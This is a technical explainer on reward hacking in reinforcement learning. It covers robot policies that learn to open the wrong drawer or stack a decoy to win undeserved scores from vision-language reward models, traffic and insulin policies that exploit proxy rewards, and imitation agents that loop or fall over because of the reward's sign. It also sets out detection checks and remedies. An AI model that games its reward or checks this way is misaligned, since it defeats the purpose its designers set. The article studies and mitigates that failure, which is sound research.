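Suppose someone tells a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before any reinforcement learning, it opens the middle drawer in 17% of attempts, opens the upper drawer instead in 14%, and achieves very little in the other 69%. A reward model scores a video of each attempt, giving an average of 0.6 when the robot opens the middle drawer, 0.55 when it opens the upper drawer, and 0.15 when it achieves very little. These numbers are invented, but they resemble those from a real experiment described below.

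Training often includes a cost for departing from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence, which takes the rollouts that the new policy produces and averages the logarithm of how much more likely it makes each one. With $\tau$ for a rollout and $\beta$ for the size of the cost, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

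Writing out the divergence and collecting terms turns this into

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta), \qquad \pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one and doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is $\pi_\beta$. In other words, ideal training takes the starting policy's rollouts and multiplies the probability of each by $e^{r/\beta}$.

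For the drawer robot, let $1/\beta = 2$ and suppose every attempt scores exactly the average for its outcome.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | Multiplier $e^{2r}$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17% | 0.6 | 3.32 | 29% |
| Upper drawer opened instead | 14% | 0.55 | 3.00 | 22% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.15 | 1.35 | 49% |

Success and the hack both become more frequent over the same period. The reward model scores the right drawer higher than the wrong one, but this doesn't help much because most of the robot's attempts score far lower than either.

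When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is approximately $1 + r/\beta$, and the share of an outcome $c$ changes by a factor of about

$$1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the outcome's average score and $\bar r$ is the average over all rollouts. Under weak optimisation, then, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the overall average, which is 0.28 here.

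Stronger optimisation raises the average score, and an outcome keeps becoming more common only while its own score is above that average. In this example, the wrong drawer peaks at about a third of attempts, when $1/\beta$ is near 8, and then declines as successes become more common. If the two scores were swapped, so that the wrong drawer got 0.6 and the right one 0.55, success would still rise at first, to 27% at $1/\beta = 2$, and someone who stopped early would see a policy that was getting better at its task. But by $1/\beta = 40$, success would have fallen to 14%, below where it started.

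### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues tested this on two robot tasks in *CRITICHACK*, an October 2026 preprint. In one, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open, and an attempt counts as a *wrong-object failure* if it fails at the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. The simulator records how far each drawer moved, so the researchers could classify every attempt without relying on the reward model.

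The policy is a diffusion policy, a neural network that turns random noise into short sequences of arm movements. Each training run fine-tuned it for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. One group of runs used Robometer, a reward model trained on comparisons between robot executions. It takes eight video frames and a written instruction and returns the probability that the robot has succeeded. Another group used RoboReward-8B, which grades robot videos from 1 to 5. A third group, the control, used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Luo and colleagues then ran the starting policy, the Robometer-trained policies and the control policies on a physical robot arm, with 120 trials for each condition.

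| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, physical | Wrong drawer, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| True drawer opening | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |

Training on either learned reward made the robot better at opening the right drawer but also much more likely to open the wrong one. In simulation, training on Robometer increased the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 9.2 percentage points more than training on the true measure did (95% interval about 5 to 13). After three more runs per reward, the gap across all eight runs was 8.3 points. On the physical robot, the gap was 14.2 points, but with only 120 trials the interval was wide, from about 4 to 25.

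The control makes this a convincing case of reward hacking. The task, starting policy and training method were the same for all rewards, and training on the true measure hardly changed how often the robot opened the wrong drawer. So the increase isn't just a side effect of the robot learning to pull on drawers more often.

Robometer's developers recommend a different recipe, which subtracts 1 from the reward at each step, adds the model's progress estimate, and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. Using this recipe raised wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 points and success by only 5.7. Opening the wrong drawer was a quick way to avoid further step penalties. In a related experiment, 89% of wrong-drawer attempts passed the 0.6 threshold, compared with 73% of successes, and they passed it earlier on average.

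Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison from another starting policy, on a second drawer layout. Robometer increased wrong-drawer failures by 5.3 points more than the true measure did. When they compared the same simulated attempts before and after training, across five runs, 302 attempts that had achieved little became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 went from success to the wrong drawer, and about as many went the other way. So the hack mostly replaced attempts that had achieved little, as the invented example would suggest. This starting policy gives less clean evidence than the first one because its earlier training had used both reward models.

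### How the error stays hidden

A designer would normally check a reward model before using it, for example by testing how well it separates successes from failures. The standard measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the starting policy's attempts at the drawer, Robometer's AUROC was 0.85, which looks good.

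The problem is that most of the failures are easy to recognise. If $S$, $W$ and $N$ stand for successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, the overall figure is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{S,\text{all failures}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{S,W} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{S,N}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The starting policy failed 424 times in 512 attempts, and 72 of these failures were wrong drawers, so $\lambda$ is 0.17. Robometer scored 0.91 at telling successes from other failures but only 0.54 at telling them from wrong drawers, which is barely better than guessing. The weighted average is $0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$. Even a model that ranked every wrong drawer above every success would have scored 0.76 overall.

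On the second layout, the ranking was reversed. Across about 21,000 attempts, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong-drawer attempt only 37% of the time, and 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts opened the wrong drawer. The overall AUROC was still 0.81.

To find out why, Luo and colleagues gave Robometer the same videos with different instructions. With an instruction to pick up a cup, nearly all scores dropped to about 0.01. With an instruction to open the top drawer, videos of the robot opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while videos of it opening the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer's scores depend on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. On these videos, the ordinary score ranked successes slightly above wrong drawers, but subtracting the score for the top-drawer instruction from the score for the middle-drawer one ranked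 successes well below them.

### Predicting the failure before training

The reweighting rule needs only rollouts from the starting policy, so a designer can apply it before training. In Luo and colleagues' version, someone runs the starting policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes and scores the videos. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they can replace, training will probably make them more common. In the drawer task, they can replace any other attempt, so the comparison is with the overall average. Robometer gave wrong-drawer attempts an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.32 overall.

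Their other task shows why it matters which attempts compete. A robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that is either blue or almost the same red. The starting policy learned from demonstrations, half of which stacked the target and half the decoy. It mostly chooses a cube by position, so swapping the cubes tends to change which one it stacks. Stacking the decoy therefore competes with stacking the target, rather than with failing to stack anything.

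Robometer happened to give higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position. With the near-red decoy, stacking the target scored 0.55 from the first position and 0.73 from the second, and stacking the decoy scored 0.52 and 0.67. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted the outcome for each of three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong cube stacked, before and after training on Robometer |
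|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy in second | the hack grows | 20% → 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy in first | no growth | 18% → 0% |
| Target in first position, near-red decoy in some attempts and blue in others | no growth | 18% → 0% |

In the first arrangement, training on true success eliminated wrong-cube stacks, so the reward model caused the increase. In the third, the blue decoy scored so low that the first position became the better choice overall. The policy chose one position for both decoys, so training with the blue one also stopped it from stacking the near-red one.

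These results are impressive because the rule correctly predicted opposite outcomes for the same reward model, robot and task. But applying the rule required knowing that the policy chose by position. In the second arrangement, stacking the decoy scored about 0.52, above the 0.34 average over all attempts, so the version of the rule for drawers would have predicted growth. Someone applying the check to a new task has to work out which behaviors the policy can trade off against each other, and may get it wrong.

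The check was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main studies across both tasks, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. They also tried to predict the size of the changes by reweighting the starting policy's attempts until the average reward rose by as much as it had in training. For Robometer on the first drawer layout, this method predicted rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong drawers, and the measured rises were 10.0 and 10.2. Other predictions were much less accurate. For a classifier trained on labelled outcomes, the predicted gain in success was 33 points and the actual gain was 16. Reweighting can only change how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, while fine-tuning also creates new ones. The main experiments also didn't use the KL penalty in the derivation, although they limited how far each update could move the policy.

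A simpler set of experiments fits the theory more closely. Luo and colleagues left the diffusion policy unchanged and trained only a selector, which picks one of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed into the policy. Across 26 settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. On the drawer task, the average-score rule correlated at 0.80 with the measured change in wrong-drawer failures, while the AUROC between successes and wrong drawers correlated at only 0.10.

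The selector also caused a collapse, which can happen when the hack scores highest. In one run on the drawer task, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-drawer outcomes rose from 8 to 54.

The check takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. On a physical robot, a person can label the videos by hand. The check's main limitation is that someone has to think of the failure first. Luo and colleagues knew to look for wrong objects, but a hack nobody had thought of could go unnoticed in a category called "other failures".

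### Putting the other objects back

If the robot earns its undeserved score by moving the upper drawer, one remedy is to hide that movement from the reward model. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues reloaded the saved simulator states, moved every object the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, and re-rendered the eight frames. They left the robot and the middle drawer unchanged. Robometer then scored the new frames with the original instruction.

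On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the average score for opening the wrong drawer from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Wrong-drawer attempts now scored below the overall average of 0.27, so the check predicted that they would not become more common. After training, the success rate rose by 14.1 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.9, almost the same as with the true measure. In the stacking arrangement where the robot had learned to stack the decoy, it never stacked the decoy after training on the re-rendered reward, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on ordinary Robometer scores.

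Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. Giving zero reward whenever another object moved by more than a millimetre was worse than doing nothing. In 85 of its 88 successes, the starting policy had nudged another drawer by at least that much, and training on this rule cut successes to 25.

The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can put objects back in place. It also prevents the reward model from penalising real damage. If a robot knocked over a vase on its way to the drawer, the new frames would show the vase standing. The method works when the unnamed objects are distractions, but is less suitable when the owner cares about them.

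### When the reward rises and the task is never solved

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which the robot, unlike the one in the drawer experiments, didn't get better at its task. A simulated arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg, a task called Assemble-Nut. The reward came from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model, which took the instruction and frames of the attempt so far and returned 1 for "completed" or 0 for "not completed". The policy collected more and more of this reward during training but never completed the task in any of five runs.

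Part of the reason is that the researchers queried the model at every step in this example to make the effect easy to see. A robot that reaches a position the model wrongly scores as success can stay there and keep collecting the reward. The model was also very inaccurate on this task. On clips cut from successful demonstrations, it returned 1 for 5.3% of the clips that stopped before completion and for only 0.6% of the clips showing the nut in place. If the same held for the policy's own attempts, finishing the job would score below average and training would discourage it.

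Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the model's instruction before training starts and leaves the model itself unchanged. It uses between 3 and 10 demonstrations, with a human label for each frame saying whether the task is complete, and it works as follows:

1. Cut each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at different frames.
2. Score the clips with the current instruction, and collect examples that the model got wrong.
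3. Give a second vision-language model these mistakes, a labelled demonstration and the error rates, and have it write a new instruction.
4. Keep the new instruction if it does better on the clips.
5. Repeat this 100 times, with ten separate searches, and use the best instruction found.

"Better" here means a higher value of

$$\text{true negative rate} + 0.01 \times \text{true positive rate}$$

so avoiding a false positive matters far more than recognising a success. An instruction that made the model always answer 0 would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Searches do get stuck on such instructions, which is why the method runs several.

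The chosen instructions produced no false positives on the demonstrations but missed many successes. For moving a can into a bin, the false positive rate fell from 26% to 0, while the share of successes that the model recognised fell from 100% to 69%. For Assemble-Nut, that share rose from 0.6% to 15%. Reweighting still favours success there, because successes score 0.15 on average and failures score 0, so the missing rewards mainly slow learning down.

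Some of the instructions are strange. One describes a blue stick as red. Another, for pushing a mug under a coffee machine, requires a small green dot to be visible near the spout. Gumbsch and colleagues think that such descriptions match how the model represents the scene. With one reward at the end of each attempt, the tuned instructions raised success rates on simulated tasks by up to 40 percentage points. On a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 attempts was 20 points higher than with the untuned instruction and about as high as with a hand-made success test.

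However, a green dot in one simulator doesn't help in a real kitchen, and Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instruction could overfit if the visual conditions change. Also, every negative clip shows part of a demonstration that later succeeded, and none shows a robot putting the wrong nut on the peg. A perfect record on these clips therefore doesn't rule out the kind of error that Robometer made with drawers.

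### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another approach is to accept that the reward is flawed and try to keep the policy where the flaws do little harm. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that people choose a reward because it makes sense for some range of ordinary behaviour. The paper represents that behaviour by a *base policy*. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, explains that this could be the behaviour a designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behaviour in the data the reward was learned from.

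A reward is a *correlated proxy* if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking then means optimising the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy earns. The correlation condition is far less strict than Skalse and colleagues' requirement that the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite order. It lets the rewards disagree completely about situations that the base policy never reaches.

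One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is short journey times, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But a policy trained on average speed learns to block the on-ramps with self-driving cars, so traffic on the motorway moves quickly while everyone on the ramp waits indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp forever, so the correlation seen in ordinary driving doesn't account for this behaviour.

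Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a policy can't do much worse than the base policy if it stays close enough to it. Let $\kappa$ be the correlation, and measure each reward in units of its standard deviation $\sigma$ under the base policy $\pi_0$. Let $\rho_\pi$ be the occupancy measure, scaled so that it sums to one, and let $J$ be the average reward under it. Then

$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2(\rho_\pi\|\rho_{\pi_0})}\right)$$

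The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ is the ratio of how often the new policy does something to how often the base policy does it, averaged over everything the new policy does, minus one. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has gone up, even though nobody has measured it. This suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty of $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which grows as the correlation weakens.

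The KL penalty that developers usually apply to language models compares the two policies' actions in each state, whereas this penalty compares how often they visit each state and action. The distinction matters because small differences in actions can add up. A robot with a 1% chance at each step of leaving its work area for good has a 63% chance of having left after 100 steps. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, one policy saved money by giving slightly less insulin than the base policy. Its individual actions were very similar to the base policy's, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement.

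The chi-squared penalty also grows much faster than the KL penalty when the policy increases behaviour that is rare under the base policy. If the policy does something 100 times as often as the base policy, that counts as $\log 100$, or about 4.6, in the KL divergence and as 99 in the chi-squared divergence.

Laidlaw and colleagues estimate these ratios by training a discriminator to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the base policy's, much as GAIL does with the expert's. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in each simulator's own units, where higher is better.

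| Training method | Traffic | Diabetes treatment | Pandemic policy | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 6.33 |
| Proxy with a chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | 8.54 |

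Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the base policy. In all four simulators, the chi-squared penalty on visits prevented this and beat the KL penalty on actions. In the pandemic simulator, however, it achieved only a small part of the possible improvement, presumably because a much better policy would have to behave quite differently from the base policy.

For each method, these figures are for the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward among those Laidlaw and colleagues tried. A designer who needs this method doesn't have the true reward, so they can't choose the strength that way or measure the correlation directly.

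### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the definition of a correlated proxy to train for the worst case. They consider every reward that has correlation $\kappa$ with the proxy under the base policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these is worst for it. PAGAR does something similar with rewards that fit the demonstrations.

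The worst case has an exact solution. Under the base policy, any reward in the set is $\kappa$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$ times something uncorrelated with the proxy, if all are measured in standard deviations. When the policy changes, the uncorrelated part could fall by as much as the change allows. If $x$ is the improvement in the proxy, the guaranteed improvement in the true reward is

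$$\kappa x - \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\rho_\pi\|\rho_{\pi_0}) - x^2}$$

Unlike Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, this one has a $-x^2$ term under the square root. The policy has to change somewhat to improve the proxy, and the $-x^2$ term keeps that minimum change from counting as dangerous.

The correlation provides no information about behaviour the base policy never shows, so the worst-case reward for it can be arbitrarily bad. In theory, the policy should avoid such behaviour completely. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still behaved this way in some simulators, because their discriminators had trained too little to give accurate ratios. Training the discriminator for longer reduced the problem even without the new objective. In the pandemic and diabetes simulators, the discriminator detected no such behaviour, but Liu and colleagues suspect it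 may have missed it.

Another version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance between cars. This rules out bizarre worst cases and shows which features the policy is most vulnerable to. It did best when the assumption was right, but did worse when the true reward depended on a feature missing from the list.

In the experiments, the new methods had better worst-case scores than the chi-squared penalty and were competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case scores are less impressive than they sound, because the new methods maximise that score directly. The correlation also still has to be guessed. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which doesn't require the true reward, but they acknowledge that there's no principled way to choose it.

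Neither method would necessarily have stopped the robot from opening the wrong drawer. In the invented example, the scores have a correlation of 0.73 with success under the starting policy, so they're a good proxy if success is all that counts. If we treat each attempt as a single choice and apply the chi-squared penalty at the strength Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, the best policy opens the right drawer in 59% of attempts and the wrong one in 41%. With the worst-case objective, the figures are 58% and 42%. Success has risen from 17% in both cases, so both guarantees hold, and there is no reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

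This happens because the robot already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts before training, so doing it more often in place of fumbling raises the score a lot with only a small departure from the starting policy. Switching from the wrong drawer to the right one would raise the score by only 0.05 and require a further departure. If the owner thinks a wrong drawer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the correlation becomes negative and the guarantees no longer apply. But a designer would notice this only by asking about wrong drawers in particular.

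The drawer experiment also suggests that the problem wasn't how far the policies moved from the starting policy. Policies trained on Robometer ended up about as far from it as those trained on the true measure, with KL divergences of 2.46 and 2.33 per decision. The run in which the selector opened the wrong drawer 54 times out of 64 even included a small KL penalty for departing from the starting selector. On the second layout, wrong drawers had increased by 0.7 points and success by 1.1 points a quarter of the way through training. By the end, wrong drawers had increased by 3.8 points and success by 8.4, so stopping earlier would have reduced successes as well as wrong drawers.

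## Can the form of the reward mislead the agent before anything is learned?

In adversarial imitation, a reward can mislead an agent even if the discriminator has learned nothing, because the formula that turns the discriminator's output $D$ into a reward has an incentive built in. If every reward is positive, the agent earns more by making the episode (its current attempt at the task) last longer, and if every reward is negative, it loses less by ending the episode sooner.

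### Why the sign matters

GAIL's reward is $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to a step having come from the expert. This reward is positive for every $D$ between 0 and 1, so the agent receives 0.01 even when the discriminator assigns a 99% probability that the step came from the policy. The alternative, $\log D$, is always negative, and gives a reward of $-0.01$ even when $D$ is 99%.

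The reward's sign would not matter if episodes never ended, because adding a constant $c$ to every reward would change every policy's return by the same amount, $c/(1-\gamma)$. But many tasks end when the agent reaches a goal or falls over, and training code usually adds no reward after that. This amounts to a reward of 0 at every later step, which is the lowest possible reward under $-\log(1-D)$ and the highest under $\log D$. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls the resulting tendencies to prolong episodes and to end them early *survival bias* and *termination bias*.

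Termination bias can be very strong. Suppose a walking robot imitates the expert perfectly for 1,000 steps, so that $D$ is 0.5 at every step. With a discount of 0.99, its return under $\log D$ is about −69. If it instead falls over at the first step, ending the episode, and $D$ for the fall is 0.01, its return is higher, at −4.6. Walking would have the higher return only if $D$ for the fall were below $10^{-30}$.

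### A loop that pays

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with three states. The agent starts in state 1 and can move to state 2. From there it can move to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to state 1. The expert goes straight to the goal in two steps. Another agent goes back once and reaches the goal in four. The best possible discriminator compares how often each of them takes each step:

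| Step | Share of the expert's steps | Share of the looping agent's steps | $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |

These rewards look sensible, since the agent gets nothing for going back and the most for reaching the goal. The two returns are

$$R_{\text{expert}} = 0.693 + 1.099\gamma$$

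$$R_{\text{loop}} = 0.693 + 0\cdot\gamma + 0.693\gamma^2 + 1.099\gamma^3$$

Subtracting 0.693 from both and dividing by $\gamma$ shows that the expert's path earns more only if

$$1.099\,(1-\gamma^2) > 0.693\,\gamma$$

which holds for discounts below about 0.73. Researchers typically use a discount near 0.99, where the expert's path returns 1.78 and the loop returns 2.44. Going back delays the reward for the goal by two steps, which costs about 2% of it, and lets the agent collect the reward for the first step again. (Kostrikov and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, which shrink every reward by the same factor and leave the threshold unchanged.)

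Retraining the discriminator raises the reward for finishing, but too slowly to stop the looping in practice. The more an agent loops, the smaller the share of its steps that reach the goal, so the discriminator gives the step that reaches it a higher reward. If the agent loops $n$ times before finishing, the reward for finishing is $\log(n+2)$. At a discount of 0.99, an agent in state 2 can earn 34.5 by looping forever, so finishing becomes the better choice only once $n$ is around $10^{15}$.

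A discriminator that never makes a mistake would have the same problem. Jena and colleagues consider one that gives the same positive reward for every expert action and nothing for any other. They show that if an agent copies the expert until the last step and then loops forever, it earns more than the expert at any discount factor above 0.618, however long the expert's path is.

*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes survival bias in robot manipulation tasks that end on success. Its rewards come from a policy's action probabilities, so the problem isn't limited to rewards from discriminators. Its remedy is to subtract the largest possible reward, which makes every reward negative. This suits tasks that can end only in success. If a robot could also end an attempt by dropping the part it was holding, the negative rewards would give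 it a reason to do so.

### Good scores without the expert

Sometimes the bias happens to favour the right behaviour. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed $D$ at 0.5 for every state and action, so the agent earned 0.69 per step whatever it did and learned nothing from the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the agent still scored around 1,000, which is about a third of the expert's score and better than behavioural cloning. So a good score on Hopper isn't by itself evidence that an agent has learned from demonstrations, and a constant reward is a useful baseline when comparing methods.

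*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduced a pair of tests for this bias. In both, an agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps or leave early. Each step has a true reward of 1 in one test, so staying is right, and −1 in the other, so leaving is right. Of three public implementations of GAIL, two matched the expert when staying was right and did worse than random when leaving was right. The third did the opposite. Someone who ran only one of the tests could have concluded that a badly biased implementation worked perfectly.

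A constant negative reward can be enough to make an agent reach the goal of a maze. In small grid worlds, Jena and colleagues gave some agents a reward of −0.69 per step and no demonstrations. These agents succeeded every time in an empty room where the episode ends only at the goal. In another room, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. The agents' success rate there was 38% according to the results table, or 25% according to the text. An agent that always opened the nearest door would succeed 25% of the time.

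Dsouza (2022) points out in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* that simulators reveal information about the task even when they hide its reward. They signal to the training code when an episode ends, and some also report whether time ran out or the agent succeeded. If a maze episode ends early only when the agent reaches the goal, an early ending means success, and a negative reward at each step gives the agent a reason to find the goal quickly.

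Dsouza tested how far an agent could get this way in two-dimensional and three-dimensional mazes where the agent sees only images. The standard method was GAIfO with the reward $\log D$. For comparison, she removed the expert's half of the discriminator's training objective, leaving it to train only on the agent's own images. She reports that the discriminator then gave every image the same negative reward. Agents trained with this reward quickly learned mazes in which the standard method failed, including some where they had to pick up a key to open a door. She thinks that trying to match the expert interfered with the incentive to finish.

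The altered method failed when the agent had to get through a gap in a strip of lava. Touching the lava also ends the episode, so a penalty for every step gives the agent no reason to prefer the goal to the lava. The failure may depend on the layout, because Jena and colleagues' agents with a constant penalty crossed a room with lava near its walls in 65% of attempts. Dsouza also found that leaked information helped less in balancing and walking tasks, including Hopper with images.

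Truly constant rewards failed in her experiments, although in theory any negative constant should work in a maze that ends only at the goal. She suggests that learning from images, poor tuning or the choice of discount could explain the failure. Alternatively, her discriminator's output may never have been quite constant, because it kept training on new images, and the small differences may have helped the agent explore. With only three runs per task, her results show that an agent can solve these mazes without the expert, but not exactly how.

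### Learning a reward for what comes after the end

Since the bias comes from the zeros after an episode ends, Kostrikov and colleagues learn the reward there as well. They add an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves:

1. Add a number to every state that is 0 during the episode and 1 after it has ended.
2. Wherever a demonstration or one of the agent's own attempts ends, add a move to the absorbing state, whose other numbers are all 0.
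3. Add a step from the absorbing state to itself.
4. Train the discriminator on these steps along with the others, and use its output to reward them too.

The last ordinary step, at time $T$, is then worth

$$r(s_T,a_T) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r(s_{\text{abs}})$$

where $s_{\text{abs}}$ is the absorbing state. Kostrikov and colleagues found training much less stable when they used this formula directly, so they let the agent learn the value of the absorbing state from experience.

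In the three-state example, an agent that matches the expert now has a $D$ of 0.5 at every step, including those after the episode ends. With a discount of 0.99, the expert's path has a return of 69.3. Looping once replaces one reward of 0.69 with 0, which lowers the return to 68.6, so the agent no longer gains by looping.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another as quickly as possible. People demonstrated the tasks in virtual reality. With 600 demonstrations and the reward $-\log(1-D)$, the agent failed completely without the absorbing state. Their full method, which includes it, learned quickly.

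Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested many versions of adversarial imitation by training more than 500,000 agents. In five of their ten tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls or drops a pen. Without an absorbing state, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the other rewards on these tasks. Adding an absorbing state removed this advantage, which suggests that it came largely from survival bias rather than imitation. GAIL's reward corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence only if all episodes have the same length, as they also note, so the theory behind GAIL doesn't rule out the loop.

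An absorbing state works less well when episodes can end in several ways. Reaching the goal and walking into lava both lead to the same absorbing state, so the discriminator can distinguish them only by the step before. An agent that copies the expert until the last step and then walks into lava may lose only 0.69 out of a return of about 69. Giving each kind of ending its own absorbing state would keep them distinct, but someone would have to label the endings, which is close to labelling success.

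Jena and colleagues compared the remedies in five grid worlds. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, out of 20 in each of three training runs.

| Reward | Empty room | Key and door | Red door among four | Red door, then blue | Goal past lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant, $\log 0.5$ | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| $\log D$ | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
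| With a learned absorbing-state reward | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

The absorbing-state method did worst in the room with four doors, as the objection predicts. But Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method with a different training algorithm, and it learned slowly. It also fell short in the key-and-door task, which has only one ending, so slow training may explain part of the gap in the other tasks.

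Adding an absorbing state also requires access to the simulator's states and episode endings, which a real robot's software may not provide. Dsouza notes that adding one may be difficult when the state is an image.

### Rewards that can take either sign

The best results in that table come from $\log D - \log(1-D)$, the reward used in AIRL. Jena and colleagues call it *neutral* because it is positive when $D$ is above 0.5 and negative when $D$ is below 0.5. With the discriminator from the three-state example, the agent gets 0 for the first step, 0.69 for reaching the goal and an arbitrarily large penalty for going back. Jena and colleagues also show that under an ideal discriminator, where every expert action earns $R$ and any other action earns $-R$, the expert's path earns a higher return than looping or stopping early, at any discount.

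Kostrikov and colleagues disagree that this is enough. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells the agent from the expert, so most of the agent's rewards are negative and it often learns to end the episode early. Jena and colleagues' argument avoids this by assuming that the agent earns $R$ whenever it acts like the expert. With the best possible discriminator, the reward is really the logarithm of how much more often the expert takes a step than the agent does. If we scale both occupancy measures to sum to one, its average over the agent's own steps is

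$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi}(s,a)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_{\pi_E}) \le 0$$

The agent loses reward on average until it matches the expert exactly. An agent that still walks badly can therefore get more reward by falling over.

Experiments on walking robots support this objection. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) compared eight reward formulas. On three simulated robots whose episodes end when they fall, GAIL's normalised scores were about 0 with the two-signed reward and at least 1 with $-\log(1-D)$. Both rewards did well on two tasks with fixed-length episodes. On a fourth walking task, the two-signed reward did poorly with one reinforcement learning algorithm and very well with another, so the formula alone doesn't determine the outcome.

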